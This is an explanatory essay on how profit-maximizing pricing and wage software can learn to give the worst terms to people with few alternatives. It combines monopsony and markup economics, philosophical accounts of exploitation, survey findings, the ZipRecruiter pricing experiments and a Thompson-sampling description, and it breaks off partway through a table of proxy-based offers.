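# Optimizers that learn to exploit people with poor outside options

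## How a lack of alternatives becomes a worse price

Firms increasingly let software set prices, wages and loan terms. Such software is an optimizer if it adjusts its offers to raise a measured objective, which here is profit. An optimizer with data about individuals can end up giving the worst terms to the people least able to refuse them, such as a nurse with only one hospital in commuting distance or a borrower whom every other lender has turned down. This can happen without anyone intending it, because it follows from the ordinary economics of pricing. Shopkeepers who remembered their customers could always do some of it without software. US lawmakers and campaigners call the use of personal data to set prices "surveillance pricing", and pay set the same way "surveillance wages".

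A person's outside option is the best thing they can do if they refuse an offer. For a worker this may be another job, unemployment benefit or time at home. It determines the worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept. A buyer likewise has a reservation price, the highest price they will pay. Firms can rarely observe these directly, but they can observe how many people leave when terms change. Economists summarize this as the elasticity facing the firm, the percentage change in one firm's workers or customers when it alone changes its wage or price by one percent. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) gives the example of an employer facing an elasticity of 2, which would lose 20 percent of its workforce if it cut wages by 10 percent. A worker or customer who seldom leaves when terms get worse is inelastic.

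In a perfectly competitive labor market, the elasticity of labor supply to each employer is infinite, so an employer that pays a cent too little loses all its workers. An employer facing a finite elasticity has monopsony power, which means it can pay less than the work is worth without losing everyone. The word means "single buyer" and dates from a 1933 book by the economist Joan Robinson. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025) recounts that the name probably hurt the theory, because for decades economists took it to apply only to company towns and similar oddities. The theory applies to any firm that must raise its wage to grow.

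### The wage rule and the price rule

Suppose a firm posts one wage for a job, and each worker it hires is worth the same amount to it. Raising the wage by a cent has a cost and a benefit. The firm pays an extra cent to everyone it would have employed anyway. It also attracts a few more workers, and on each of them it earns the gap between the value of the work and the wage. Profit peaks where the cost and the benefit are equal:

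workers already hired = extra workers per unit of wage × (value − wage)

The elasticity, e, is the number of extra workers per unit of wage, multiplied by the wage and divided by the workers already hired. Substituting it in gives value − wage = wage/e, and therefore

**wage = value × e/(1 + e)**

The markdown is the gap between pay and the value of the work. Kline measures it as a share of the value, which makes it 1/(1 + e). Azar and Marinescu, in *Monopsony power in the labor market*, measure it as a share of the wage, which shows how much pay would rise if the employer's power disappeared. When the elasticity e is 2, the same wage has a markdown of 33 percent on Kline's measure and 50 percent on theirs, so comparing figures from different papers requires checking which measure each one uses.

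Prices work the same way in reverse. A seller that raises its price by a cent gains a cent on every sale it keeps and loses the whole margin on every sale it doesn't. With n for the elasticity of customers, ignoring the minus sign, Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, derive the standard result that the margin, as a share of the price, equals 1/n. Rearranged, that is

**price = cost × n/(n − 1), for n above 1**

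where cost means the cost of supplying one more unit. Take a product that costs 10. If customers have an elasticity of 5, the most profitable price is 12.50. If they have an elasticity of 2, it is 20. The markup, the gap between price and cost, goes from 2.50 to 10 although the product and its cost are identical.

The formula does not include poverty, so a buyer need not be poor to face a high margin. CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers*, a textbook unit, reproduces estimates from the US car market in which the Mazda 323 and Nissan Sentra, which competed with many similar small cars, had elasticities of a little over 6 and margins of 16 percent of the price. The Lexus LS400 and BMW 735i had elasticities of 3.1 and 3.4 and margins of around 30 percent. People who buy a large BMW are not short of money, but they face a higher margin because the car they want has few close substitutes.

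### Two groups of workers

Now suppose each completed task is worth 24 to a firm, and two groups of workers do the task equally well. Group A has decent alternatives, and its reservation wages are spread evenly from 16 to 26. Group B's are spread evenly from 8 to 18.

If the firm offers group A a wage w between 16 and 24, a share (w − 16)/10 of the group accepts, and the firm earns 24 − w on each worker. Profit is highest at w = 20, where 40 percent accept. Raising the wage from 20 to 21, or 5 percent, would bring in another 10 percent of the group and increase hiring by 25 percent, so the elasticity at 20 is 5. The wage rule gives the same wage, 24 × 5/6 = 20. For group B the best offer is 16, so the firm pays B a fifth less than A for the same work. At that wage 80 percent of B accept and the elasticity is 2, and the rule again gives the same wage, 24 × 2/3 = 16.

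Bargaining can produce the same two wages. If a worker's outside option is worth 16 and the worker and firm split the surplus evenly, the surplus is 24 − 16 = 8, each side takes 4, and the wage is 20. With an outside option of 8, the surplus is 16, each side takes 8, and the wage is 16. Even this seemingly fair split passes half of the difference in outside options on to the wage. The results match the posted wages because reservation wages are evenly spread. In Kline's more general formula, the wage is a weighted average of the lowest reservation wage in the group and the value of the work, and an even spread makes each weight one half. However, a posted wage of 20 turns away the 60 percent of group A who want more, while bargaining over known outside options of 16 and 8 excludes nobody.

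How much the firm gains depends on what it knows. With 100 people in each group:

| What the firm can do | Wage for A | Wage for B | Hired from A and B | Firm's profit | Workers' gain over their reservation wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post one wage for everybody | 18 | 18 | 20 and 100 | 720 | 520 |
| Post a wage for each group | 20 | 16 | 40 and 80 | 800 | 400 |
| Pay each person their own reservation wage | 16 to 24 | 8 to 18 | 80 and 100 | 1,420 | 0 |

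Telling the groups apart raises profit by 11 percent, helps group A, hurts group B, and leaves hiring at 120. Knowing each person's reservation wage nearly doubles profit compared with a single wage. It also creates 60 more jobs, because the firm can attract one more worker without raising everyone's pay. Kline points out that such an employer hires everyone whose work is worth more than their alternative. The bottom row is the best of the three by total surplus, the usual economic yardstick, but its workers are no better off than if they had refused the job.

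Few employers have come close to the bottom row. Kline lists some reasons: outside options are hard to verify, negotiation takes time, and unequal pay for similar work damages morale and can break the law. Better data mainly makes outside options easier to verify.

The example also predicts that if everyone's outside option improves by a dollar, the posted wage rises by 50 cents. But Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), whose work Kline discusses, found that an extra dollar of unemployment benefit in Austria raised wages by only 2.6 cents after two years. Kline suggests this is because firms also recruit people who already have jobs. Outside options affect the posted wage through the people who are close to refusing it, so if nearly all the unemployed would accept the going wage anyway, a somewhat higher benefit changes few decisions and gives the employer little reason to raise pay.

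### One firm and the whole market

Bread is a necessity, and households cut back only a little when its price rises. Suppose the price elasticity of demand for the whole market is 0.5. A single baker still can't charge what it likes, because its customers can buy from the baker next door.

Kaplow and Shapiro give a formula for this, for sellers of identical goods:

firm's elasticity = [market elasticity + (1 − market share) × rivals' supply elasticity] / market share

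Suppose ten bakers sell 100 loaves each. If one of them raises the price of bread by 1 percent, households buy 5 fewer loaves out of 1,000. If the other nine still bake 900, the first baker loses all 5 sales, which is 5 percent of its 100, and so faces an elasticity of 5 in a market whose elasticity is 0.5. That is the minimum, because the rivals may respond to the higher price by baking more. If they bake 1 percent more, they add 9 loaves, the first baker loses 14, and the elasticity is 14. If a loaf costs 10 to bake, the first baker's most profitable price then falls from 12.50 to about 10.77.

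The same holds for jobs. Caldwell and colleagues split a worker's response to one employer's wage into parts, including moves between that employer and each rival and moves in and out of work. The moves between employers add to the market-wide response, so every worker's labor supply is more elastic to a single firm than to the market as a whole, unless that firm is the only employer.

So we can't infer much about what one seller can charge for a product from people's need for it. But competition among the ten bakers protects only the households that can buy from more than one of them. If only one baker delivers to a housebound customer, that baker has no competition for the customer's business.

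### When customers have nowhere else to go

For that customer the elasticity is 0.5, so n/(n − 1) is negative and the price rule gives no usable price. If the baker charges such customers 10 percent more, sales fall by about 5 percent and revenue rises by about 4.5 percent. The baker also spends less on flour, so profit rises. Further increases are profitable for the same reason, so no price maximizes profit while the demand facing the firm stays inelastic. The price then stops rising only when a rival enters the market, a legal cap binds or the buyer's budget runs out.

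In practice, a household's budget usually limits its purchases gradually. As bread takes up more of the household's income, each further price increase drives away more sales, until the elasticity rises above 1 and the price rule applies again. Kaplow and Shapiro note that elasticity generally varies with the price, and that the formulas hold at the price the firm ends up choosing. Elasticities measured from sales data can therefore mislead, because a seller that has already raised its price as far as is profitable faces an elasticity above 1 even if its customers have no alternative. Customers who buy less when the current price rises may simply be unable to afford more.

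This runaway case can't happen with wages, because an employer who cuts a wage can save no more than the wage itself, while a price has no built-in upper limit. The wage rule works for any elasticity above zero. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a worker whose output is worth 24 gets 8.

### Where poor outside options come from

Quite different predicaments can produce the same low elasticity, and they call for different remedies.

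The simplest cause is a shortage of rivals. If the bakers merged into two firms, each with half the market, the minimum elasticity facing each would drop from 5 to 1. But the number of firms is an unreliable guide to their power. Jobs are plentiful and easy to find on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) explain in their *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* how employers there could still have considerable power, either because workers prefer particular tasks or because finding the best task takes effort. Caldwell and colleagues think that differences in what workers want from a job are probably the main source of employers' power generally. This makes it harder to infer hardship from behavior, since someone who stays after a pay cut may be trapped or may simply like the work.

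Search costs can raise prices even when many sellers offer an identical product. Peter Diamond proved a version of this in 1971, and Ellison's 2022 MIT lecture *Consumer Search* sets out the argument. Suppose each buyer pays a small cost for every price quote, and all sellers charge the same price, below what a monopolist would charge. One seller can then raise its price by slightly less than the cost of another quote without losing any customers. Every seller has the same incentive until the price reaches the monopoly level. Undercutting that price doesn't attract more buyers, because they learn of the discount only after they have arrived. Later models soften the result by adding some buyers who compare prices for free. Prices then vary between sellers, and they approach cost as these shoppers become more numerous or search costs fall. But in one such model, by Stahl, prices converge on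 the monopoly price as the number of sellers grows without limit.

Urgency and debt make it harder to wait for a better offer. People with savings or access to credit can turn down a bad one, but someone without either who has rent due on Friday can't, and existing debts make each week without income more expensive. *Selling labor low* (Jayachandran, 2006) studied farm wages in 257 Indian districts between 1956 and 1987, using rainfall as a source of good and bad years. Where workers are poorer, less able to migrate and shorter of credit, a bad year lowers wages more, because people have to work whatever the pay. Landowners benefit because their wage bill falls when their harvest does. Labor supply is inelastic across the whole market, so pay can fall even where landowners compete for workers.

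Legal status can keep workers from taking jobs they know about. Kline gives the example of guest-worker programs such as the US H-1B visa, whose limits on changing employer may allow larger markdowns. Non-compete clauses in employment contracts, which forbid employees to leave for a competitor, can have a similar effect even where courts won't enforce them, if workers believe they are binding. Research that Caldwell and colleagues cite finds that these clauses are common even in such places.

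Mistaken beliefs matter well beyond contracts. Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) note in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* that Robinson listed ignorance, along with distance and attachment to a firm, among the reasons workers stay put. They asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to move to their next-best employer, and compared the answers with the pay changes of coworkers who had left and been unemployed before their next job. Workers whose pay stood to change by 10 percent expected a change of about 1 percent. They seemed to assume that other firms paid roughly what their own did, so people in low-paying firms were too pessimistic about their alternatives. In the accompanying model, employers can take advantage of this because workers with good alternatives behave as if they had none, which lets low-wage firms keep them.

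Of all these causes, mistaken beliefs look the easiest to fix. In a separate online experiment, the same researchers told some participants what similar workers earned. Participants revised their beliefs, and each 10-percentage-point rise in what they thought they could earn elsewhere increased their stated probability of quitting by 2.6 points. These were intentions given at the end of a survey, and the researchers did not track who actually left.

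## When profiting from someone's lack of alternatives is exploitation

Economists have a measurable definition of "exploitation", which A. C. Pigou worked out in 1920 and Joan Robinson refined in 1933. An employer exploits its workers if it pays them less than an extra worker adds to the value of its output. In the earlier example, where each task is worth 24, a firm that pays group A 20 and group B 16 exploits A by 4 and B by 8. Exploitation in this sense is the same as the markdown, and it carries no moral judgment. A hospital exploits even a rich surgeon if it pays her slightly less than she brings in.

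The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) raises several objections to using a wage below the worker's marginal product as a moral test for exploitation. The test rules out exploitation under perfect competition by definition, when that conclusion should require an argument. It applies equally to land and capital. And if each additional worker adds less than the last, the non-exploitative wage for the same work rises whenever a colleague quits.

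Most philosophers take exploitation to mean taking unfair advantage of someone. Using another person's weakness can be fair, as when a chess player does it to win a game. A person can also be exploited without ending up worse off than before. Philosophers disagree mainly about what makes the advantage unfair.

### What counts as unfair

In a tract of 1695, John Locke argued that a merchant may charge more for corn in Dunkirk, where there is nearly a famine, than in Ostend, because that is the market price in Dunkirk. The buyers must still be able to afford it. But if anchors normally sell for 100 pounds, a seller who charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 acts unjustly. For Locke, a seller may raise prices because goods are scarce across a market, but not because one buyer is desperate. A firm that uses software to identify customers who can't shop elsewhere, and charges them more,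 is in the same position as the anchor seller.

The going price can be unfair, for example where one firm controls the market. Alan Wertheimer therefore compares a price with what the good would sell for in a competitive market where neither side takes advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. For the housebound bread customer, that is roughly what other households pay the ten bakers, plus the cost of delivery. But pressure on a buyer often seems harmless. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller does nothing wrong by accepting the higher price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the degree and source of the pressure matter, so the same price looks worse if the buyer is starving, or if a thief took the lunch.

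Splitting the gains equally is a simpler standard for a fair deal, but it fails in the case philosophers discuss most, in which a lost hiker in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values survival at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller, the hiker gets 99.9 percent of the gains, and an equal split would put the fair price at about $500,000.

Other philosophers look beyond the price. Nicholas Vrousalis thinks the wrong is domination, in which one party enriches itself by getting the other to treat its power over them as a reason to comply, even if the terms are fair. Richard Arneson replies that a sandwich seller has this kind of power over any hungry customer, and that it is hard to see a wrong in the sale unless the price is also unfair. Ruth Sample thinks that treating someone with unmet basic needs only as a chance for profit fails to respect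 them. Her view explains why overcharging for insulin seems worse than overcharging for a yacht. But two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and a rich man can still get an unfair price for his yacht. Need therefore seems a better guide to how bad an exploitative deal is than to whether a deal is exploitative.

How someone came to lack alternatives may also matter. Hillel Steiner argues that a low wage is exploitative only if an earlier injustice took away the worker's better options. On this view, an employer that profits from an unjust restriction on changing jobs would be exploiting people, but one that profits from a remote location would not. Robert Goodin rejects this because he thinks we should protect vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable.

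### The argument, tested on hard cases

We can set out the case against charging people more because they are stuck in four steps:

1. The buyer accepts the terms because they have no good alternative.
2. The seller sets the terms for that reason, and not because this buyer costs more to serve.
3. The terms are worse for the buyer than fair terms would be.
4. Gaining in this way wrongs the buyer, even if the buyer agrees and is better off than with no deal.

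The same steps apply to pay, with a worker in place of the buyer.

A rich buyer who never compares prices looks the same in the seller's data as a captive customer, because both stay when the price goes up. But the rich buyer has alternatives and doesn't bother to use them, so the argument for exploitation fails at its first step. They are also not in need, and they could end any power the seller has over them in a few minutes. Exploitation is harder to rule out when a worker wrongly believes that other firms pay no better, as many of the German employees described earlier did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the state might have grounds to step in when people know enough to refuse a harmful deal but don't know that a better one is available.

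The objection to charging a riskier borrower more interest fails at the second step if the extra interest only covers the lender's extra expected losses. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) excludes cost differences from its definition of price discrimination for this reason. However, risky borrowers often have few lenders to choose from, so one interest rate can include both a charge for risk and a charge for lacking alternatives, and only the second is open to the objection.

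Student discounts complicate the third step, because judging the terms requires a benchmark. Nobody thinks a cinema exploits students by charging them less. Whether it treats everyone else unfairly depends partly on what it would have charged without the discount. Other customers lose nothing if the full price would have been the same, but they do lose if the cinema raised it once it could tell students apart, although most of them could easily stay at home. The benchmark also matters for wages. Group B's wage of 16 was 2 below the single wage the firm would otherwise have posted, but 8 below the 24 that a perfectly competitive market would pay.

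Philosophers dispute the fourth step most. Suppose a swimmer is drowning, and the owner of the only boat within reach demands $100,000 for a rescue. The swimmer has no alternative, the rescue costs the owner very little, and the price is far above normal. But the swimmer is glad to pay, and is much better off than if the boat had never come.

### Is a bad deal worse than no deal?

The same puzzle arises after a natural disaster, when someone drives in with generators and sells them at inflated prices. Few people would have blamed the seller for staying home, and the buyers would rather have a generator than keep their money. So how can it be worse to offer them some help than none?

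In philosophy, the non-worseness claim holds that dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than not dealing with them, provided that you have a right not to deal, both sides gain, both consent and nobody else suffers. If it is true, a firm with no duty to hire or serve someone does nothing worse by offering poor terms that the person accepts than by ignoring them. In the earlier wage example, an employer that paid each person their reservation wage hired 60 more people than one that posted a single wage, and none of the 60 was worse off than without the job.

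Zwolinski (2008), in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, argues that gouging is usually permissible, should be legal, and need not reflect badly on the seller's character. The blog post *Is price gouging good?* (2019) summarizes the economic side of his defense. High prices encourage people to buy ice cheaply elsewhere and truck it into the disaster area, and they encourage buyers to take less and leave more for others. These benefits depend on the price being high across the whole market. A high price quoted privately to one captive customer doesn't signal to other suppliers where goods are needed, and it doesn't ration anything if the seller has plenty in stock.

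The non-worseness claim doesn't depend on those benefits, though, and people have applied it well beyond disasters. Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, describes how defenders of sweatshops use it, arguing that the workers choose the job and have no similar source of income. *Exploitation's grounding problem* argues separately that, because the weaker party's consent is morally valid, many standard examples of exploitation are not wrong.

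One reply is that walking away is often not permitted. The boat's owner has a duty to save the swimmer, so refusing would not be innocent. Brake (2020), in *Price gouging and the duty of easy rescue*, argues that gouging violates such a duty, and that this distinguishes corporations from individual entrepreneurs. On this view, the person who stays at home may be more blameworthy than we thought. The reply works well for rescues and perhaps for essential medicines, but less well for jobs and hotel rooms, which firms usually have no duty to provide to any particular person.

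Another reply accepts that the firm could have walked away but holds that anyone who chooses to deal takes on a duty to deal fairly. An employer need not create a job, but if it does, most of us think it must not pay women less than men for doing it, even if every woman prefers the job to unemployment. On this view, the exploited person is worse off than they would be under a fair deal. Zwolinski himself has written that it would be wrong to rescue a traveler from the desert in exchange for everything they own, because the terms are unfair. That judgment is consistent with the non-worseness claim only if leaving the traveler there would also be wrong.

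Even if a deal is wrong, banning it may be a mistake. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good. If a ban on low wages closes a factory, its workers lose the best option they had. Allen Wood points out that governments can instead give vulnerable people resources so they don't need to accept such offers. Wertheimer argues that whether to ban a deal depends on how the seller would respond. If the law stops a lone rescuer from charging a fortune, they may still carry out the rescue for a reasonable fee, but a firm in a highly competitive market can't offer a better price.

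This last point seems to me the important one for personalized prices and pay, because the realistic alternative is usually a single price for everyone. When the firm in the earlier example could not tell its two groups apart, it paid 18 and hired all 100 members of group B. Those workers should compare the 16 they get under separate wages with 18, not with having no job. But a ban on separate wages would also reduce the number of group A members who take the job from 40 to 20.

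### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that most people dislike personalized prices even when they stand to benefit. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch adults in April 2016. More than 80 percent thought it to some extent unfair for an online store to charge people different prices for the same product, and 72 percent leaned toward a ban. About 65 percent found even a discount based on online behavior unacceptable, and the share was almost the same whether they or other people would get the discount.

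In November 2016 the same researchers asked 1,202 people about fifteen specific practices. They subtracted the percentage who found each one clearly unacceptable from the percentage who found it clearly acceptable:

| Practice | Net acceptability |
|---|---|
| Supermarket discount for loyalty-card holders | +32 |
| Student discount | +27 |
| Market vendor asks less from people who look poor | −22 |
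| Supermarket charges more in a street with high rents | −48 |
| McDonald's charges more at an airport, at no extra cost to itself | −58 |
| Hotel site charges Apple users more | −75 |

The airport result fits the idea that people object to profiting from a captive customer. But respondents also disliked the supermarket's higher prices, which reflect higher costs and can be avoided by walking a few blocks. They liked discounts for students but disliked discounts for people who look poor, though both help people with little money. Wording probably explains some of the pattern, because respondents viewed examples described as discounts more favorably. The surveys are ten years old, and more than half of the first group said they had never encountered online price discrimination.

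Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* describes a newer study of how people understand exploitation itself. People across the political spectrum saw it as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes, a view that combines unfairness with something like domination.

### Exploitation without intent

Suppose a firm sets its software to maximize profit, and the software raises prices for housebound customers. Nobody at the firm decided to charge them more or knows that it happened. Has anyone exploited these customers?

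The software is a poor candidate for the exploiter, because philosophers generally agree that an exploiter must benefit, or at least try to, and the extra profit goes to the firm. Whether the firm is an exploiter depends on whether exploitation requires a particular state of mind, such as intent, or only unfair gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a period when American women often became teachers because other professions, such as law and medicine, would not admit them. Schools gained unusually able staff, and this may have been exploitative even if nobody planned it.

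Benjamin Ferguson thinks an unfair gain is exploitation only if the person who gains believes that it wrongs the other party, or ought to believe it. He adds this condition because nearly every transaction is probably a little unfair to someone, and usually neither side knows which of them is getting too much, so we can't reasonably blame either. The words "ought to" cover negligence. For example, some slaveholders may have sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races, but they had plenty of evidence against it.

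Under this condition, responsibility for pricing software falls on its owner and depends on what the owner could have found out. A firm may have a decent excuse in the first week, but a much weaker one after its own sales reports show the highest margins on customers who have no other shop. Choosing not to look is also a weak excuse, because the price rule predicts higher margins on people who seldom leave.

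Vrousalis's account fits this case less easily. It requires the weaker party to act because of the other's power, and a customer who sees only one price may not know that the seller is using power over them.

### Low willingness to pay and few alternatives

In 2012, researchers found that the website of Staples, an office-supply chain, charged less to visitors who had a competitor's store within 20 miles (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Personalised Pricing*, 2021). Customers on lower incomes paid more on average, apparently without Staples intending it. The case is a counterexample to the argument by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, that personalized pricing mostly means discounts for price-sensitive customers, who often have low incomes.

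Both things can happen because two different limits determine what a person will pay a particular seller:

**reservation price = the smaller of (what the product is worth to the buyer, given their budget) and (a rival's price + the cost of reaching the rival)**

For a product that people can do without, such as a streaming service, the most a buyer will pay often depends on how much they have to spend. Poor households have less, so a seller that knows this will offer them a discount. For necessities, the cost of the buyer's alternatives matters more. Suppose a medicine is worth $100 to each of two equally poor households, and a rival pharmacy sells it for $20. One household can get there for $2, so it will pay up to $22. The other has no car and would spend $25 on the trip, so it will pay up to $45. Better data about these households helps the seller charge the second one more than twice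 as much.

Personalized prices therefore tend to help poor people who have a low willingness to pay and hurt those who have few alternatives. The same person can gain when buying entertainment and lose when buying medicine. Personalized pay mostly hurts poor people, because people without savings will accept lower pay and an employer that knows this can offer it.

### How much buyers lose in total

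Economic theory doesn't settle whether buyers as a group gain or lose. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, illustrate this with six buyers who value a product at $1, $2 and so on up to $6. Suppose there are seven buyers at each value, 42 in all, and the product costs almost nothing to supply:

| How the seller groups the buyers | Prices | Buyers served | Profit | Buyers' gain |
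|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | $4 | 21 | $84 | $21 |
| Values of $1, of $2–3 and of $4–6 | $1, $2, $4 | 42 | $119 | $28 |
| Each value separately | $1 to $6 | 42 | $147 | $0 |
| Mixed groups | $1, $2, $3 | 42 | $84 | $63 |

The mixed groups use a method from *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013). The first group contains all seven $1 buyers and one buyer from each higher value. The seller earns $12 there by selling either to all twelve at $1 or to the three who would pay $4. The second group contains the remaining six $2 buyers and three buyers from each higher value. It brings in $36 whether the seller sells to all 18 at $2 or to nine at $4. The last twelve buyers form the third group, which brings in $36 at either $3 or $4. If the seller picks the lower price each time, everyone buys and the seller earns no more than it did with one price. A very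 slight change in the groups would make the lower prices strictly more profitable.

Bergemann and colleagues proved that any division of the gains between a single seller and its buyers is possible within three limits: buyers cannot lose by buying, the seller earns at least as much as it could by charging everyone the same price, and the combined gains cannot exceed those from making every worthwhile sale. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a supporting proposition of the 2015 published version, but the main theorem stands.

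The theorem covers every possible grouping, and a profit-maximizing firm has no reason to choose the mixed groups. If it can observe each buyer's value, it earns $147. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company that had the data and wanted to help consumers might create mixed groups for sellers. It would have to assign people with the same value to different prices at random, so buyers would still have a reason to hide what they would pay. The theorem also doesn't distinguish a buyer with little money from a buyer with a good alternative if both would pay $2, so it doesn't show which kind of buyer gains.

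Dubé and Misra tested personalized prices at ZipRecruiter, an online service that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. Its standard price for small employers was $99. In August and September 2015, the researchers showed each of 7,867 prospective customers a price chosen at random from ten, ranging from $19 to $399. About 24 percent subscribed at $99 and 11 percent at $399. They then estimated how employers' price sensitivity varied with what the employers had reported when registering, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits it offered.

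ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little to maximize profit. Dubé and Misra estimated a price elasticity of demand of only 0.33 at $99. The best single price was $327, which would raise revenue per prospective customer by 55 percent. Personalized prices would add a further 19 percent. The personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277.

| Estimate per prospective customer | Single price of $327 | Personalized prices |
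|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $39 | $47 |
| Customers' gain | $95 | $71 |

Personalization gave 63 percent of customers a price below $327, but the rest lost so much that customers' total gain fell by 25 percent. That drop was about three times the increase in revenue. Every personalized price was above the $99 that ZipRecruiter had been charging.

A second experiment in October and November 2015 tested these predictions on new customers, with personalized prices capped at $499. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at a single price of $249, and $41.59 with personalized prices. The difference between personalized prices and the $249 price narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The researchers estimated that the cap helped customers considerably, leaving their total gain only 2 percent lower than at a single price of $327, though 11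 percent lower than at $249, the single price ZipRecruiter actually adopted.

Smaller employers tended to get the lower prices, and Dubé and Misra show that personalized pricing can be better overall if we give enough extra weight to customers who gain little. CCIA cites the experiment in its defense of personalized pricing, but the customers were businesses buying a recruiting service, a very different case from poor households buying medicine. The registration data also didn't include which other recruiting services each employer could use, so the experiment can't show whether employers with few alternatives paid more.

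Hiding data from the seller didn't reliably help customers either. When Dubé and Misra simulated prices based on only some of the registration data, customers did worse in several cases than when the seller used all of it. Customers did best under the single price.

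## How a pricing system learns who will accept a bad deal

Although a firm can rarely observe outside options, its records show the offers it made and the answers it got, and an optimizer can learn from these which people tend to accept poor terms. The usual method is a loop:

1. Log each offer, the features of the person who received it, and whether they accepted.
2. Vary some of the offers, so that similar people see different terms.
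3. Fit a model of the chance that someone accepts, given their features and the offer.
4. Make each new person the offer with the highest expected profit.
5. Add the answers to the log and repeat.

Skipping the second step can make the later steps unreliable. If managers have always offered more to workers who seemed likely to refuse, the log will show more refusals at higher offers, and the model may wrongly predict that cutting pay attracts workers. ZipRecruiter's random prices ruled out this kind of mistake.

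For wages, the objective in the fourth step is

**expected profit = (value of the work − wage) × chance that this person accepts this wage**

When a system sets prices, its expected profit from a person is the price minus the cost, multiplied by the chance that the person buys. The most profitable price tends to be higher for people who would still buy after an increase, just as the most profitable wage tends to be lower for people who would still accept after a cut.

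A common choice for the chance of acceptance is the logistic function, which *Episodic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Conversion Models* (2025) suggests for customers deciding whether to buy at a given price. Adapted to wages, it is

**chance of acceptance = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b·x + c·w)))**

where w is the wage, x is a list of the person's features, and the firm estimates a, b and c from the log. The chance is one half when w = −(a + b·x)/c. Half the people with features x would accept that wage, so it is their median reservation wage. The fitted model therefore contains an estimate of reservation wages, although the log has no such column.

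### One algorithm in full

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, treats pricing as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler can find out which machine pays best only by playing, and each play on a bad machine costs money. Similarly, a seller learns only whether a customer bought, not the most they would have paid. The problem is called a contextual bandit if the system has data about the customer before it chooses an offer.

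Always choosing the offer that looks best so far is a poor way to learn. As Rawat recounts, the economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that such a seller can get stuck on a bad price forever, because it stops collecting information about the others. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids this by adding some randomness. For a firm that earns 24 from each task, it works like this:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the unknown numbers a, b and c, wide enough to reflect how little the firm knows.
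2. When a worker arrives, look up their features x.
3. Draw one set of values for a, b and c at random from the distribution.
4. Treat those values as correct. For every wage on the firm's menu, multiply 24 − w by the chance of acceptance, and offer the wage with the highest result.
5. Observe the answer. Multiply the probability of each possible set of values by the chance it gave to that answer, then rescale the probabilities so they sum to one.
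6. Return to step 2 with the new distribution.

The fifth step applies Bayes' rule, which gives no simple formula for the logistic model, so firms approximate the result. At ZipRecruiter, Dubé and Misra gave the customers in their data random weights and refitted their model many times, treating each refit as one draw from the posterior. They averaged profit over all the draws because they were setting prices after an experiment and did not need to keep exploring.

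To see why the random draw helps, suppose 80 percent of a group of workers would accept a wage of 16 and all of them would accept 18. The firm earns an average of 6.4 per offer at 16 and 6 at 18. Suppose it already knows that everyone accepts 18, but the only two workers it has offered 16 both refused, which had a 4 percent chance of happening. If the firm started out treating every acceptance rate at 16 as equally likely, its best estimate is now 25 percent, for a profit of only 2 per offer. If it always acted on its best estimate, it would offer 18 forever. With Thompson sampling, the acceptance rate drawn for 16 has a 0.25³, or 1 in 64, chance of exceeding 75 percent, the rate above which 16 is more profitable than 18. The firm therefore tries 16 again about once in every 64 workers, and more often after some of them accept. This simplified version learns about each wage separately, whereas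 the logistic model also uses answers to nearby wages.

This kind of learning costs a seller little revenue. According to Rawat, a seller that knows nothing about demand has to earn less than if it had charged the best single price from the start, and the loss grows with the square root of the number of customers. After 10,000 customers, the loss is roughly 100 customers' worth of revenue, or 1 percent. Sellers that know more about the shape of demand can lose much less.

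Walmart's website has used Thompson sampling. Rawat describes a five-week experiment on about 5,000 items in which it raised revenue per item by a statistically significant amount. The system learned how demand for each item responded to its price, but it did not set prices for individual shoppers.

### What a feature is worth

In the earlier wage example, the firm offered all 200 workers a wage of 18 and earned 720, or 3.6 per offer. When it offered 20 to group A and 16 to group B, it earned 800, or 4.0 per offer. A feature that separates the groups therefore raises the firm's earnings by 0.4 per offer.

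The system can collect that 0.4 without representing need, or even groups. The feature could be commuting distance, a credit score or the hour at which someone opens an app, as long as it separates people who would accept 16 from people who wouldn't. Dubé and Misra note that they didn't have to interpret the features to solve their pricing problem. They also point out that 30 yes-or-no features can define more than a billion types of customer, too many for anyone to review by hand.

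### Why deleting a feature doesn't help much

Suppose the firm deletes the column that records each worker's group. The model now estimates acceptance from whatever columns remain, and for any wage

chance of acceptance = chance of being in A × A's acceptance rate + chance of being in B × B's acceptance rate

where the chances of being in each group depend on the remaining features. Any feature that makes membership of B more likely will therefore change the best offer. Such a feature is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about another feature the system was not given. Nobody has to choose a proxy or know that it is one, because the fitting step gives weight to anything that helps predict acceptance.

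How much a proxy matters depends on how accurate it is. Here are the most profitable offers in the wage example:

| What the system sees | Offer to likely A | Offer to likely B | Profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 18 | 3.60 |
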